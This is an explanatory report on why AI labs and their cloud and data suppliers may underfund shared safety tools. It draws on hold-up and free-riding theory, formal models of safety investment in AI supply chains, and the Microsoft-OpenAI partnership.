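# Who pays for safety tools shared by AI labs and their cloud and data suppliers

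## Shared safety tools and why firms may underfund them

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train large AI models. Most labs rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and buy training data, human labelling and testing from smaller contractors. Shared safety tools are software, hardware and services that reduce harm from AI and work only if both a lab and one of these suppliers use or maintain them.

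Economists have reasons to expect that labs and their suppliers will together spend too little on shared safety tools, meaning less than the amount that would leave the companies best off jointly. They worked out most of those reasons decades before modern AI, in work on coal mines, car bodies and printing presses. It is hard to tell whether labs and their suppliers actually fall short of that amount, because few of them publish what they spend.

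### What a lab shares with its suppliers

Misuse monitoring detects customers who use a model for fraud, cyberattacks or more serious harm. Weight protection guards against theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Data screening removes illegal, private or tampered material from training data. Test environments are sealed-off computer systems where a lab can see what a model does when, for instance, it has the means to attack other machines. One company can buy part of each of these tools on its own.

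| Tool | The lab can buy alone | The supplier can buy alone | Both must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitoring | Filters and account checks on the lab's own website and programming interface | Identity and payment checks on cloud customers | Detection of misuse when customers reach the lab's model through the cloud provider's platform |
| Weight protection | Encryption of stored copies, limits on staff access | Guards, locks and network defences at the data centre | Confidential computing: hardware that keeps data and code encrypted even from the operator of the machine |
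| Data screening | Filters on the data that arrives | Checks on workers and sources | Records that trace each item to its origin in a form the lab can use |
| Test environments | A sealed system on the lab's own machines | The outer walls of a system that a contractor hosts | Isolation of a lab's model while it runs inside the contractor's system |

A lab can improve the filters on its own website without anyone else's consent. If it buys too few, the likely cause is that most victims of misuse have no connection to the lab, so it doesn't bear their losses. The tools in the last column have the same problem and another: each company's spending is useful only if a second company, with its own budget and lawyers, later cooperates.

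### Hold-up

Much of the spending on a shared tool is relationship-specific investment, which loses most of its value if the partner leaves. A cloud provider that has trained its security staff on one lab's model and connected its logs to that lab's detection software cannot easily sell the result to another lab. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) counts specialised equipment, sites and dedicated capacity among such assets, along with skills that people learn only during the contract. He points out that a buyer may choose among many bidders when it signs, but by renewal it faces only one supplier that knows its business.

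Each side can then exploit the other. Economists call this hold-up. One partner uses the other's sunk investment to demand better terms, and the prospect of this discourages the investment beforehand. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrated this with a printing press. Its owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day and just breaks even, since the machine costs him $4,000 a day and running it costs $1,500. Once the press is in place, moving it elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day after running costs, and the next-best customer on the spot would pay $3,500. The publisher can now claim to be having a bad year and offer a little over $3,500. The owner has no better customer and the offer still covers his running costs, so he accepts and loses nearly $2,000 a day to the publisher. If there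 were no second customer, he would have $3,000 a day at risk.

The press owner can also threaten to report a breakdown just when the newspaper has to go out. Klein and colleagues argued that such disputes create costs as well as shifting money between firms, because firms that foresee them make fewer specialised investments and spend on standby equipment and larger stocks that they would otherwise not need.

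Contracts sometimes prevent all this, but most are incomplete because nobody can specify in advance what each side must do in every situation. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can have more impurities than the parties can list. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and because the contract does not rule it out, the mine can ask a high price for switching. A monitoring agreement between a lab and a cloud provider has the same weakness, because the people who draft it cannot describe the attacks that will occur two years later.

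*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list, and residual rights, which cover everything else. It defines ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. If a contract between a coal mine and a power plant doesn't specify the type of coal, the mine's owner chooses it, and the plant has to pay for a different choice. Grossman and Hart assume the payment leaves each side with what it would have had without a new agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds.

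Under this rule, a worthwhile safety tool can go unbuilt. Suppose a tool costs $12 million to build and is worth $20 million to a lab and its cloud provider together, and nothing to anyone else. Building it would leave the pair $8 million better off. If the cloud provider builds it and the two settle the price afterwards, the $12 million has already been spent and doesn't affect the bargaining. Without a deal each side gets nothing, and with one they have $20 million to divide, so each takes $10 million. The provider would lose $2 million, and because it expects this, it doesn't build the tool.

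Now suppose the tool, which costs the provider 12 to build and is worth 20 to the lab, is also worth 8 to another customer. The provider could sell to that customer for 8. Selling to the lab instead adds 12 in value, and the provider gets half of that, so it collects 14 and builds the tool at a profit of 2. More generally, if the other customer values the tool at *a*, the provider collects 10 + *a*/2 and builds once *a* reaches 4. The other customer doesn't have to buy the tool, because the option of selling to it raises the price the lab pays. The same holds when the lab is the builder, which is one reason it matters whether a lab depends on a single cloud, as OpenAI long did on Microsoft's, or uses several, as Anthropic does.

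The figure of 14 depends on the bargaining rule. In some other bargaining models, an outside offer matters only if it exceeds what the builder would get without it. Since 8 is less than 10, the builder would still get 10 and still refuse. Grossman and Hart expect their results to hold for many other ways of dividing the gain, but the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Few safety tools are all or nothing, since a company can monitor well or badly. Suppose a builder invests an amount *i* at a cost of *i*²/2, so that each further step costs more than the last, and the tool is worth *v* × *i* to the builder and its partner together. Their joint gain, *vi* − *i*²/2, is largest at *i* = *v*, where it equals *v*²/2. A builder that bears the whole cost but expects to keep half the value maximizes *vi*/2 − *i*²/2 instead, so it invests only *v*/2. The joint gain is then 3*v*²/8,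 a quarter below the maximum. With *v* = 10, the builder invests 5 instead of 10, and the joint gain is 37.5 instead of 50. The builder gets 12.5 of that, and its partner, which invested nothing, gets 25. Hold-up can therefore lead to a weaker tool rather than a missing one, and an outsider would find the weakness much harder to notice.

The loss grows with the number of parties whose consent the builder needs. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, imagine a chef who can spend 100 on learning a cuisine for one wealthy customer, who values the resulting service on board a yacht at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the customer, expects a third of the 240, or 80, and does not train. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef expects half, or 120, and trains. In the continuous version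 above, a builder who keeps only a third of the yield wastes four ninths of the possible joint gain. A monitoring tool that a lab, a cloud provider and an outside software vendor can each block faces the same problem as the chef's service when the skipper owns the yacht.

### Free-riding and the weakest link

Free-riding means benefiting from something that others pay for while contributing little or nothing. Unlike hold-up, which arises between partners who need each other, it can happen without any partnership. Suppose five firms would each gain 4 from a tool that costs 12, such as a shared list of known attackers that makes every platform safer. The total benefit is 20, as before, so the tool is worth building, but a firm that built it alone would pay 12 to gain 4. If all five shared the bill, each would pay 2.4 and come out 1.6 ahead. But if the other four will pay anyway, at 3 each,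 the fifth does better by staying out and gaining 4 for nothing. If every firm reasons this way, nobody pays and the tool isn't built.

The argument depends on what happens when one firm refuses to pay. If the other four make up the difference, refusing is profitable. If the five sign a pledge under which the tool goes ahead only when all of them pay, a firm that refuses loses its own benefit of 1.6, so refusing is no longer attractive. The incentive to underfund is strongest when firms can contribute any amount and the tool improves with each extra dollar, because that dollar produces about $1.67 of benefit for the group but only 33 cents for the firm that gave it.

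Some kinds of protection depend on the least careful participant. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link case in 1983 and illustrated it with an imaginary island whose residents each build a stretch of the sea wall. Water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Protecting model weights is somewhat similar. If a lab keeps copies in several data centres, its weights are only as safe from theft as the worst-guarded copy, so spending on security at the other centres does little.

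If each of the five firms must now spend 2.4 on its own defences, and each gains 4 only if all five do so, no firm benefits from holding back when the others spend, since it would save 2.4 and lose 4. A firm may still hold back if it doubts the others. If it thinks that each of the other four will spend with probability *p*, independently, it expects to gain 4 × *p*⁴ and will spend only if *p* is at least 0.88. With ten firms the threshold rises to about 0.94. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary funding falls short by less in the weakest-link case than in ordinary free-riding, because no firm can rely on another's effort in place of its own. That conclusion depends on the firms having similar stakes. A small contractor that would gain only 1 from the common protection will not spend 2.4 on it, and the other four then gain nothing.

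Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied a milder form in 2003, using airlines that transfer luggage to one another. An airline can check its own bags but not those that arrive from a partner. In an invented example, an airline that doesn't check its own bags has a 20% chance of losing 100, a careless partner's bags bring a 30% chance of the same loss, and checking costs 16. If the partner checks, the airline checks too, because it would otherwise expect to lose 20. If the partner is careless, the airline doesn't check, because checking would bring its expected cost to 46, compared with 44 for not checking (the loss can happen only once). It is therefore stable for both airlines to check or for neither to, since neither gains by changing its choice alone, but each bears a cost of 16 if both check and an expected 44 if neither does.

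### Why the remedies differ

The two-company and five-firm examples both have a cost of 12 and a benefit of 20, but a remedy for one can be useless for the other. A long-term contract between a lab and its cloud provider can secure the provider's return, but it doesn't require three other companies that benefit without signing to contribute. A pooled fund collects from all five firms, but it doesn't help a company that has spent money it can't recover on one partner's systems and now has to bargain with that partner alone.

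The simplest remedy for hold-up is to agree on how to split the cost before anyone builds the tool. In the example, each side expects to end with 10, so the tool gets built under any split of the 12 in which neither side pays more than 10. Hart notes that the distortion disappears whenever the parties can write the investment into a contract in this way. They can do so for servers and licences but hardly for the attention of good engineers, which is where theorists expect the shortfall.

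A long contract can also fix the price of the finished tool. If the lab commits to paying 15 on delivery, both sides gain, provided a court could tell a working tool from a poor one. Where no court could, Klein and colleagues relied on the value of future business. A company will keep its word as long as it expects more profit from the relationship than it could gain by cheating once. They also noted that this incentive breaks down if both sides know when the relationship will end.

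If the cloud provider owns a fifth of the lab's equity, it gets 10 from the bargain and, as a shareholder, a fifth of the lab's 10. The total of 12 covers the cost. This assumes that the two companies still bargain as if they were unrelated. Common ownership removes the bargaining, but it may also discourage new ideas. Hart expects the manager of a mine owned by a power plant to have fewer ideas because she needs the plant's permission to try them. Similarly, a lab that bought its security contractor might get security that is more obedient but less inventive. Williamson mentions a less drastic option, which is to redesign the product so that less of it is specific to one partner, with some loss of performance. For a lab, that would mean monitoring software that runs on any cloud but is less closely tied to each cloud's records.

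Preventing free-riding requires either compulsory payment or a reason for firms to pay willingly. Members of an industry body can pay fees into a common fund. If the fund can keep its tool from non-members, firms have a reason to keep paying. If everyone benefits regardless, someone, usually a regulator, has to make the holdouts pay. In the weakest-link case, where shared safety depends on the least protected firm, money matters less than assurance that other firms are doing their part, which audits and minimum standards can provide. The firms with the most to lose may also find it worthwhile to pay for the defences of the firm with the least to lose.

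A legal mandate can get a tool built despite hold-up, but leave the company that builds it worse off than if the law had never passed. Suppose that the lab is the builder and that a regulator fines it 6 if it has no working tool. After the lab has built, a failure to agree would cost it 6 and cost the cloud provider nothing, so an agreement adds 26 and each side takes 13. The lab ends with 7 from the bargain, against a cost of 12. It builds anyway, because losing 5 is better than losing 6. The provider, which has no duty under the law, collects 13, whereas an even split without the fine would have given it 10.

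None of this shows that a particular low level of spending is a mistake. Williamson proposes a stricter test, under which an existing arrangement counts as efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative whose gains exceed the cost of switching to it. By that standard, a lab and a cloud provider that spend half the ideal amount on shared safety tools are not underfunding them if the contracts needed to secure the rest would cost more to write and enforce than they would bring in.

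### How hold-up theory has fared outside AI

The best-known statistical evidence comes from the coal industry. In a 1987 article, Paul Joskow studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. He found that buyers and sellers committed themselves for longer, and relied less on repeated bargaining, when relationship-specific investment, such as a power plant built beside its mine, was more important.

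Cause and effect are hard to separate in a comparison of this kind, because a utility may build beside a mine when it already expects a long contract. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this by using the 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act, which the utilities had not chosen. He compared how contracts changed for the utilities it affected and for others, and found wide support for the theory's prediction about what happens when investments become less specific.

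Coal is only a small part of the evidence. Williamson, citing a published review, counts more than 800 empirical tests of his branch of the theory by 2006 and describes them as broadly corroborative, though he is the theory's leading author. The coal studies are also limited in what they can prove about safety tools, because they measure the form and length of contracts, not investment that never took place. Taken at face value, they show companies anticipating hold-up and writing longer contracts to avoid it. This supports the claim that hold-up is a real danger but weakens the claim that it must lead to underfunding.

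Economists also dispute the theory's foundations. In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that fully rational parties could write a procedure into the contract, with announcements, challenges and fines, that would make each side tell the truth, so neither would need ownership as a protection. Hart accepts the logic but replies that he knows of no company that has ever used such a procedure. He concludes that the parties are not fully rational, which contradicts the theory's own assumption. Hold-up may therefore be a sound description of what companies fear, even though economists disagree about why contracts cannot prevent it.

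The most common textbook case is also the most disputed. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year agreement with Fisher Body, which made closed metal car bodies and needed expensive stamping machines. As Klein and colleagues told the story, General Motors promised to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher so that Fisher could invest safely. That promise exposed General Motors to overcharging, so the contract also fixed the price at cost plus 17.6%, with a ceiling tied to what other buyers paid and compulsory arbitration. Demand for closed cars then soared, and by 1924 they made up more than 65% of General Motors' output. Fisher was producing far more bodies per dollar of capital, but the price formula did not reflect this, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors found the arrangement intolerable and bought the rest of the company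 in 1926.

There were reasons to doubt parts of this account from the start. General Motors had already bought 60% of Fisher's shares in 1919, so the hold-up story works only if the Fisher brothers still kept control, as Klein and colleagues believed they did. The complaints about prices and plants come from testimony that Alfred Sloan, the former head of General Motors, gave in an antitrust case in the early 1950s. The government claimed in that case that the merger was instead meant to secure Fisher's glass orders for the chemical company DuPont.

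Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, returned to the case and presented the 1978 article as an extension of Ronald Coase's 1937 work on why firms exist. Coase disagreed, and in 2000 he published a study of the merger that found no sign that Fisher had refused to build near General Motors' factories. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber concluded in the same year that General Motors had merged to coordinate production, and that the two companies had trusted each other. Klein was still publishing on the contract in 2008.

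Robert Freeland argued, also in 2000, that the merger gave the Fisher brothers more leverage over General Motors, because the company now depended on keeping them. Hart's version of the theory allows for this, since buying a mine is worth little if nobody can replace its manager. A lab that buys a contractor for the skill of a few security engineers could face the same problem, because the engineers would be as free to threaten to leave after the purchase as before.

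## What formal models of safety spending in AI supply chains predict

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the safety spending of a lab that sells several competing firms access to its language model.

### A lab and its customers

In Tsoy's example, the customers are travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. The chatbot may give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, damaging the agency's reputation or getting it fined. More safety training makes such accidents rarer. The lab can train the model before selling access, which helps every agency. Each agency can also train its own version further, but only that agency benefits.

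The game has four stages, and at each one the companies foresee what will follow:

1. The lab decides how much safety training to pay for.
2. Each agency negotiates its access fee with the lab, separately but at the same time as the others.
3. Each agency decides how much extra training to buy.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust.

The lab therefore spends its money before it knows what fee it will get, which exposes it to hold-up.

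An agency's cost per sale is *c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* is the accident cost that training can remove. The agency's total safety is *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is its own training and *n* is the lab's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the lab's general training carries over to the agency's work. At ρ = 0.5, the lab has to quadruple its training to double its contribution to total safety. The exponent β measures how fast accidents fall as total safety rises. At β = 1, doubling total safety halves the removable cost. Gordon and Loeb used the same form in 2002 for the risk of security breaches.

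A unit of training costs the lab λₚ and an agency λ. Tsoy starts *n* at 1 to represent the safety the model has before any extra training, so the lab pays λₚ(*n* − 1).

Each agency and the lab then agree on the fee that maximizes (agency's gain)^(1 − φ) × (lab's gain)^φ, where each side's gain is how much better off it is than with no deal. The exponent φ, between 0 and 1, is the lab's bargaining power. If the agency pays a subscription (a fixed sum on top of the running cost), the lab gets a share φ of the joint gain, so φ = 0.5 gives the even split that Grossman and Hart assumed.

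Many labs instead charge per token, the unit of text by which they meter use. That raises the agency's cost of each sale, so it sells less and loses market share to rivals. Let *M* be the number of consumers and *q* the amount that each buys from an agency, so that *Mq* is the agency's sales. Let *A* be the profit an agency loses when its cost per sale rises by 1, and *B* the profit it loses when the lab's fee per sale rises by 1. With a subscription, *B* equals *Mq*. With a charge per token, *B* equals *A*, which exceeds *Mq* when the agencies compete. For each dollar of profit that the fee costs an agency, the lab receives *Mq*/*B* dollars.

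### How far the lab falls short

An agency buys training until the last unit saves only as much as it costs, which happens when its total safety reaches *k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β)). The agency buys the difference between *k*ₘ and the safety the lab has already provided, *n*^ρ, or nothing if the lab has provided *k*ₘ or more.

While the agencies are still buying, each extra unit of *n*^ρ saves every agency λ. If there are *m* agencies, the lab collects a fraction φ*Mq*/*B* of that saving from each of them, and it stops at

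*n* = (*m* × φ*Mq*/*B* × ρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ)).

Maximizing the combined profit of the lab and the agencies means counting the whole saving, so φ*Mq*/*B* drops out and the level becomes (*m*ρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ)). Dividing the level that includes φ*Mq*/*B* by this one cancels the number of agencies and the costs of training, which leaves a ratio of (φ*Mq*/*B*)^(1/(1 − ρ)). With a subscription, φ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the ratio is 0.5², or one quarter.

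This matches the continuous example in the previous section, where a builder that kept half the value also spent a quarter of the ideal amount. Here *n* is the spending and *n*^ρ is the strength of the tool, so the lab's contribution to safety is half the ideal.

The one-quarter ratio is sensitive to both exponents, which Tsoy does not estimate. If the lab's bargaining power φ is 0.8, the ratio is 64%. If φ stays at 0.5 but ρ is 0.8, the ratio is about 3%, because returns to the lab's training then diminish slowly and a small loss of incentive leads to a large cut in training. Charging per token also lowers the ratio. With ten agencies whose products are moderately close substitutes (γ = 0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical), about 81 cents of each dollar reaches the lab and the ratio falls to about one sixth.

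Hold-up causes this gap, since the lab can refuse access to any agency that doesn't pay. If φ were 1 and the agencies paid by subscription, the gap would disappear.

### Duplicated spending

When the lab underfunds safety in this range, each agency makes up the shortfall, so the total safety of its product stays at *k*ₘ. But every agency then pays separately for what the lab could have bought once.

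The table applies the formulas to invented numbers for the case with subscriptions. Both φ and ρ are 0.5, β is 1, both training costs are 1, and *bA* is 64, so *k*ₘ is 8. The agencies serve separate regions and barely compete.

| | Ten agencies, market outcome | Ten agencies, highest joint profit | Forty agencies, market outcome | Forty agencies, highest joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's training, *n* | 6.25 | 25 | 74.3 | 117.9 |
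| Its contribution to safety, *n*^ρ | 2.5 | 5 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Each agency's own training, *k* | 5.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total safety of each agency | 8 | 8 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| New spending by all companies | 60.25 | 54 | 73.3 | 116.9 |

With ten agencies, the companies spend 6.25 more than they need to and get the same safety. Accident rates would not reveal the excess, and someone who looked only at total spending might think the industry generous.

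The agencies could fix this by paying the lab in advance. Raising training spending from 6.25 to 25 would save each agency 2.5, half of which would go to the lab through a higher fee. The lab would collect an extra 12.5 in fees but spend an extra 18.75 on training, losing 6.25. If each agency paid it 1 beforehand, the lab would gain 3.75 overall and each agency 0.25. But the lab would still gain if only seven agencies paid, so each has a reason to leave the payment to the others. This free-riding prevents the agencies from solving the hold-up problem. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests that a regulator could subsidize the lab's training and recover part of the money by taxing the companies.

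Total safety falls below the level that maximizes joint profit once the best level of shared training would by itself take the agencies past *k*ₘ. In the example, this happens above sixteen agencies. With twenty, the market still delivers 8, but joint profit is highest at 8.6. Above 32 agencies, the lab provides more than 8 even in the market outcome, so the agencies stop buying and no longer make up the difference. With forty agencies, total safety is about a fifth below the joint optimum.

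That result holds only if the agencies barely compete. When they compete, each has an extra motive to avoid accidents, because having fewer accidents lets it take sales from its rivals. With ten agencies and γ = 0.5, a cut in one agency's accident costs is worth four times as much to that agency as to the industry, and at β = 1 the agencies end up with twice the total safety that would maximize joint profit. Competition can also push the lab's training above the joint optimum. With forty agencies, φ = 0.5 and subscriptions, any γ above 0.05 is enough. Tsoy therefore predicts that customers will generally spend more on safety than is best for their industry, but only that the lab may spend less.

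The effect of a minimum standard depends on whom it binds. In the ten-agency case, a rule that forces the lab up to 25 would save the wasted 6.25 and leave safety at 8. A rule on the agencies' total safety raises safety only if it requires more than 8. If either rule is too strict, the agencies may give up the model or the lab may leave the market.

### When weak rules reduce safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a general-purpose AI developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model agree on how to share revenue before either invests in safety. The developer then raises the model's safety to some level, and the specialist raises it further. Revenue grows in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company pays for its own improvement.

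In one worked example, two companies split revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Each company adds 0.25 units, for a total of 0.5, and earns a profit of 0.1875. If each added 0.5 units, the total would be 1 and each would earn 0.25. A prior agreement therefore doesn't prevent underinvestment if it shares only revenue and each company bears the full cost of the safety it adds.

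Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 the pair reached without the rule. The developer can then skip its step. The specialist has to do all the work, at a cost of 0.2401, and still accepts because its half of the revenue is 0.245. The developer earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875, and safety falls to 0.49. At equal shares, any required level between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a badly chosen one can cut safety by almost a quarter. If the companies set the shares with the rule in mind, the developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue, and safety is still 0.49.

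Setting a minimum safety level for both companies works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, each earns 0.25 and the product is twice as safe as without regulation. The rule assures each company that the other will do its part, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost function and its lack of detailed competition and fee bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. A developer whose revenue share is already fixed loses nothing by leaving work to the specialist, as long as the specialist has to meet the floor anyway. In Tsoy's game, a lab that cut its training would leave the agencies with larger bills, and they would agree only to lower fees. Late bargaining therefore makes the lab bear part of the cost of the training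 it cuts, although it also creates the hold-up problem.

The two models also bear on who should be liable for accidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the standard argument from the economics of accident law that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that faces no liability will probably underinvest in reducing it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies that check AI output before using it, since each pays the full cost of checking while much of the benefit goes to others. The amount of checking approaches zero as the share of the damage they must pay for approaches zero.

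In Tsoy's model, the lab bears no accident costs but still invests in safety because it can charge higher fees for safer models. If a regulator moved part of the agencies' existing liability to the lab, the lab would raise its fees, and neither the lab nor the agencies would change their investment. This result depends on the lab and each agency bargaining over the agency's training together with the fee. If a contract cannot specify safety effort, the lab cannot control the agency's training this way, and who is liable does affect investment.

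### The price of computing power

The price a cloud provider charges for computing power can affect a lab's safety effort, even if the provider builds no safety tools. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that race to develop a system. Each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts all the labs.

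When computing power gets cheaper, labs can use more of it for both performance and safety. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical labs, safety rises with the price of computing power only if θ > α/β. Here α measures how fast safety grows with the computing power devoted to it, β measures the same for performance (and is unrelated to Tsoy's β), and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If a lab then doubled its computing power for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster would fall by about 16% at θ = 1.5 and rise by about 19% at θ = 0.5.

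Discounts for one lab work differently. A large enough discount brings the probability of a safe outcome close to 1, since rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can afford to be careful. A moderate one may reduce safety, even if it goes to a lab that is somewhat more worried about safety than its competitors. Jensen and colleagues note that cloud providers regularly offer such discounts and cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Their results come from solving the game on a computer for many combinations of parameters and have not been proved in general. The result for large discounts also assumes the prize for winning is fixed. A lab that valued stronger models for their own sake might spend the savings on performance.

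*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models product quality when firms pay to adapt a developer's model on the developer's computers. In this model, subsidies for computing power benefit consumers only when the costs of computing or preparing data are already low.

### Putting the cloud provider upstream

In Tsoy's model, the lab supplies its customers, but in most cases this report covers, the lab is the customer of a cloud provider or data supplier. The model's four stages still make sense if a cloud provider replaces the lab and several labs replace the agencies, but some results change.

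In Tsoy's formula, the upstream company's spending grows with the number of customers that benefit. With φ = ρ = 0.5, subscriptions and equal training costs, it spends nothing beyond the baseline unless it has more than four such customers. A cloud provider may have thousands of customers but only a handful of frontier labs among them. With three labs, it would stay at the baseline of *n* = 1, although joint profit would be highest at 2.25. If the provider can supply safety at a quarter of what it costs a lab, it chooses 9, a quarter of the joint optimum of 36, provided that the labs still add their own spending. A tool that fits only one lab's systems is the hardest to fund, because there is only one customer to charge.

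Private spending also cannot replace every shared tool. An agency can replace the lab's training with its own, but a lab cannot install confidential computing hardware in someone else's data centre or read logs that the cloud provider keeps to itself. The sum *k* + *n*^ρ is the wrong formula for such tools. If total safety instead equals the smaller of the two contributions, as in the weakest-link case, and the other numbers from the ten-agency example stay the same, the supplier would contribute about 4.7 in the market outcome and each customer would match it, so total safety would also be about 4.7. The joint optimum is about 5.5, which would leave each customer about 15% less safe than at that optimum. The reassuring result about duplicated spending therefore holds for data filters or model training that either side can do, but not for tools that need both sides to contribute.

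A cloud provider that resells a lab's model is both upstream and downstream of the lab. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) documents companies that use AI models through cloud providers, such as Adobe through Google Cloud and Ant Group through Microsoft's Azure. Misuse on the provider's platform can damage its own reputation, so it has a reason to spend on monitoring. The upstream company in Tsoy's model has no such reason. Tsoy's model fits weight theft more closely, because the lab loses most when thieves copy its weights, while the cloud provider controls the building where they are stored.

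Having a choice of clouds may have little effect on safety investment. Tsoy finds that competition among suppliers lowers their fees but doesn't change how much they invest in safety, because a rival's offer reduces a supplier's fee by a fixed amount regardless of its safety spending. That reduction can still determine whether a supplier stays in the market. The result also depends on there being some cost of switching, since otherwise suppliers would undercut each other until none could recover its investment.

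### Harm to outsiders

Tsoy covers only everyday errors that become rarer as training data grows, and excludes catastrophic risks. The agencies care about accidents because they pay for them, and the model's main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers from accidents. A market that delivers *k*ₘ is therefore safe enough only when judged by what accidents cost the companies. Most victims of a large cyberattack using stolen weights would be outsiders, so the level the companies choose could be far too low even with no hold-up between them.

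Models that do include catastrophe tend to leave out how suppliers might help pay for safety. The cloud provider in the model of Jensen and colleagues sets a price and contributes nothing else to safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) examines whether a lab should take the computing power for extra safety research from its customers or from its work on stronger models. In the baseline scenario, the lab should take it from customers if they would receive more than 63.5% of its computing power once the race for stronger models is over, and otherwise from the work on stronger models. Taking computing power from customers for safety research, mostly early on, cuts the assumed probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Those probabilities are inputs to a scenario, not forecasts. The model also assumes that the lab's computing power is already committed,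 so the lab never has to ask a cloud provider to pay for part of the research.

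## Microsoft and OpenAI: one lab tied to one cloud

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 until January 2025. It is also one of OpenAI's main investors and now trains models that compete with OpenAI's. Hold-up theory should apply to this pair more than to most, because each company spent money and effort that it could not easily have moved to another partner.

The most detailed public account of the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships. The companies' evidence ends in September 2024, and staff blacked out parts of it and often did not say which company a document came from.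 A finding about "at least one" partnership may therefore concern Anthropic and its cloud providers rather than Microsoft and OpenAI.

### What each company sank into the partnership

Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft e OpenAI* breaks this down into about €900 million in 2019, up to €1.8 billion in 2021, €9 billion in 2023 and €670 million in 2024. OpenAI promised to spend billions of dollars on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending because part of the investment returns to the investor as revenue. They suggest that cloud providers may have used it to limit their possible losses.

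In 2020 Microsoft also announced a supercomputer that it had built with OpenAI for OpenAI's exclusive use, and said it was among the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world. FTC staff point out that other developers might struggle to adapt their models to it even if Microsoft let them use it, because Microsoft designed it to train OpenAI's models.

OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and an edit to its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. Leaving Azure would have meant similar work. A lab's switching cost is what it must spend to move from one supplier to another, which can include fees for taking data out and rewriting software for different chips. OpenAI's contract was a further barrier, because while Azure was its exclusive cloud, OpenAI could not simply turn to a second provider when Azure ran short of machines.

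The two companies also worked on each other's technology. Microsoft showed OpenAI the designs for Maia, its own AI chip, and OpenAI tested them with its models and helped refine them. In at least one of the three partnerships, employees could join teams at the other company and spend most of their time there. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

The machines may have been less specific to OpenAI than they look. One cloud provider, which FTC staff do not name, wrote that it could resell whatever it built for its AI partner or use it internally. In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it lacked the AI capacity to meet demand. With that many customers waiting, it would have had little to fear from OpenAI leaving or demanding better terms. But an engineer's knowledge of one partner's systems can't be resold that way, and monitoring and testing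 depend heavily on such knowledge.

FTC staff sort the main contract terms into equity and revenue, control, cloud spending, shared resources and product expansion, with no category for safety tools. This is weak evidence that the contracts ignore safety, because the staff were studying competition.

### From exclusive cloud to first choice

In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal, which let it claim new orders before a rival could. It gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* puts Microsoft's stake after the change at roughly 27%. OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Azure remained the only cloud on which outside developers could buy access to OpenAI's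 models through an API.

That restriction lasted about six months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI planned to sell its products on Amazon Web Services and that Microsoft feared this would violate their contract. Amazon had just taken part in OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, according to Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*. The two chief executives reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves.

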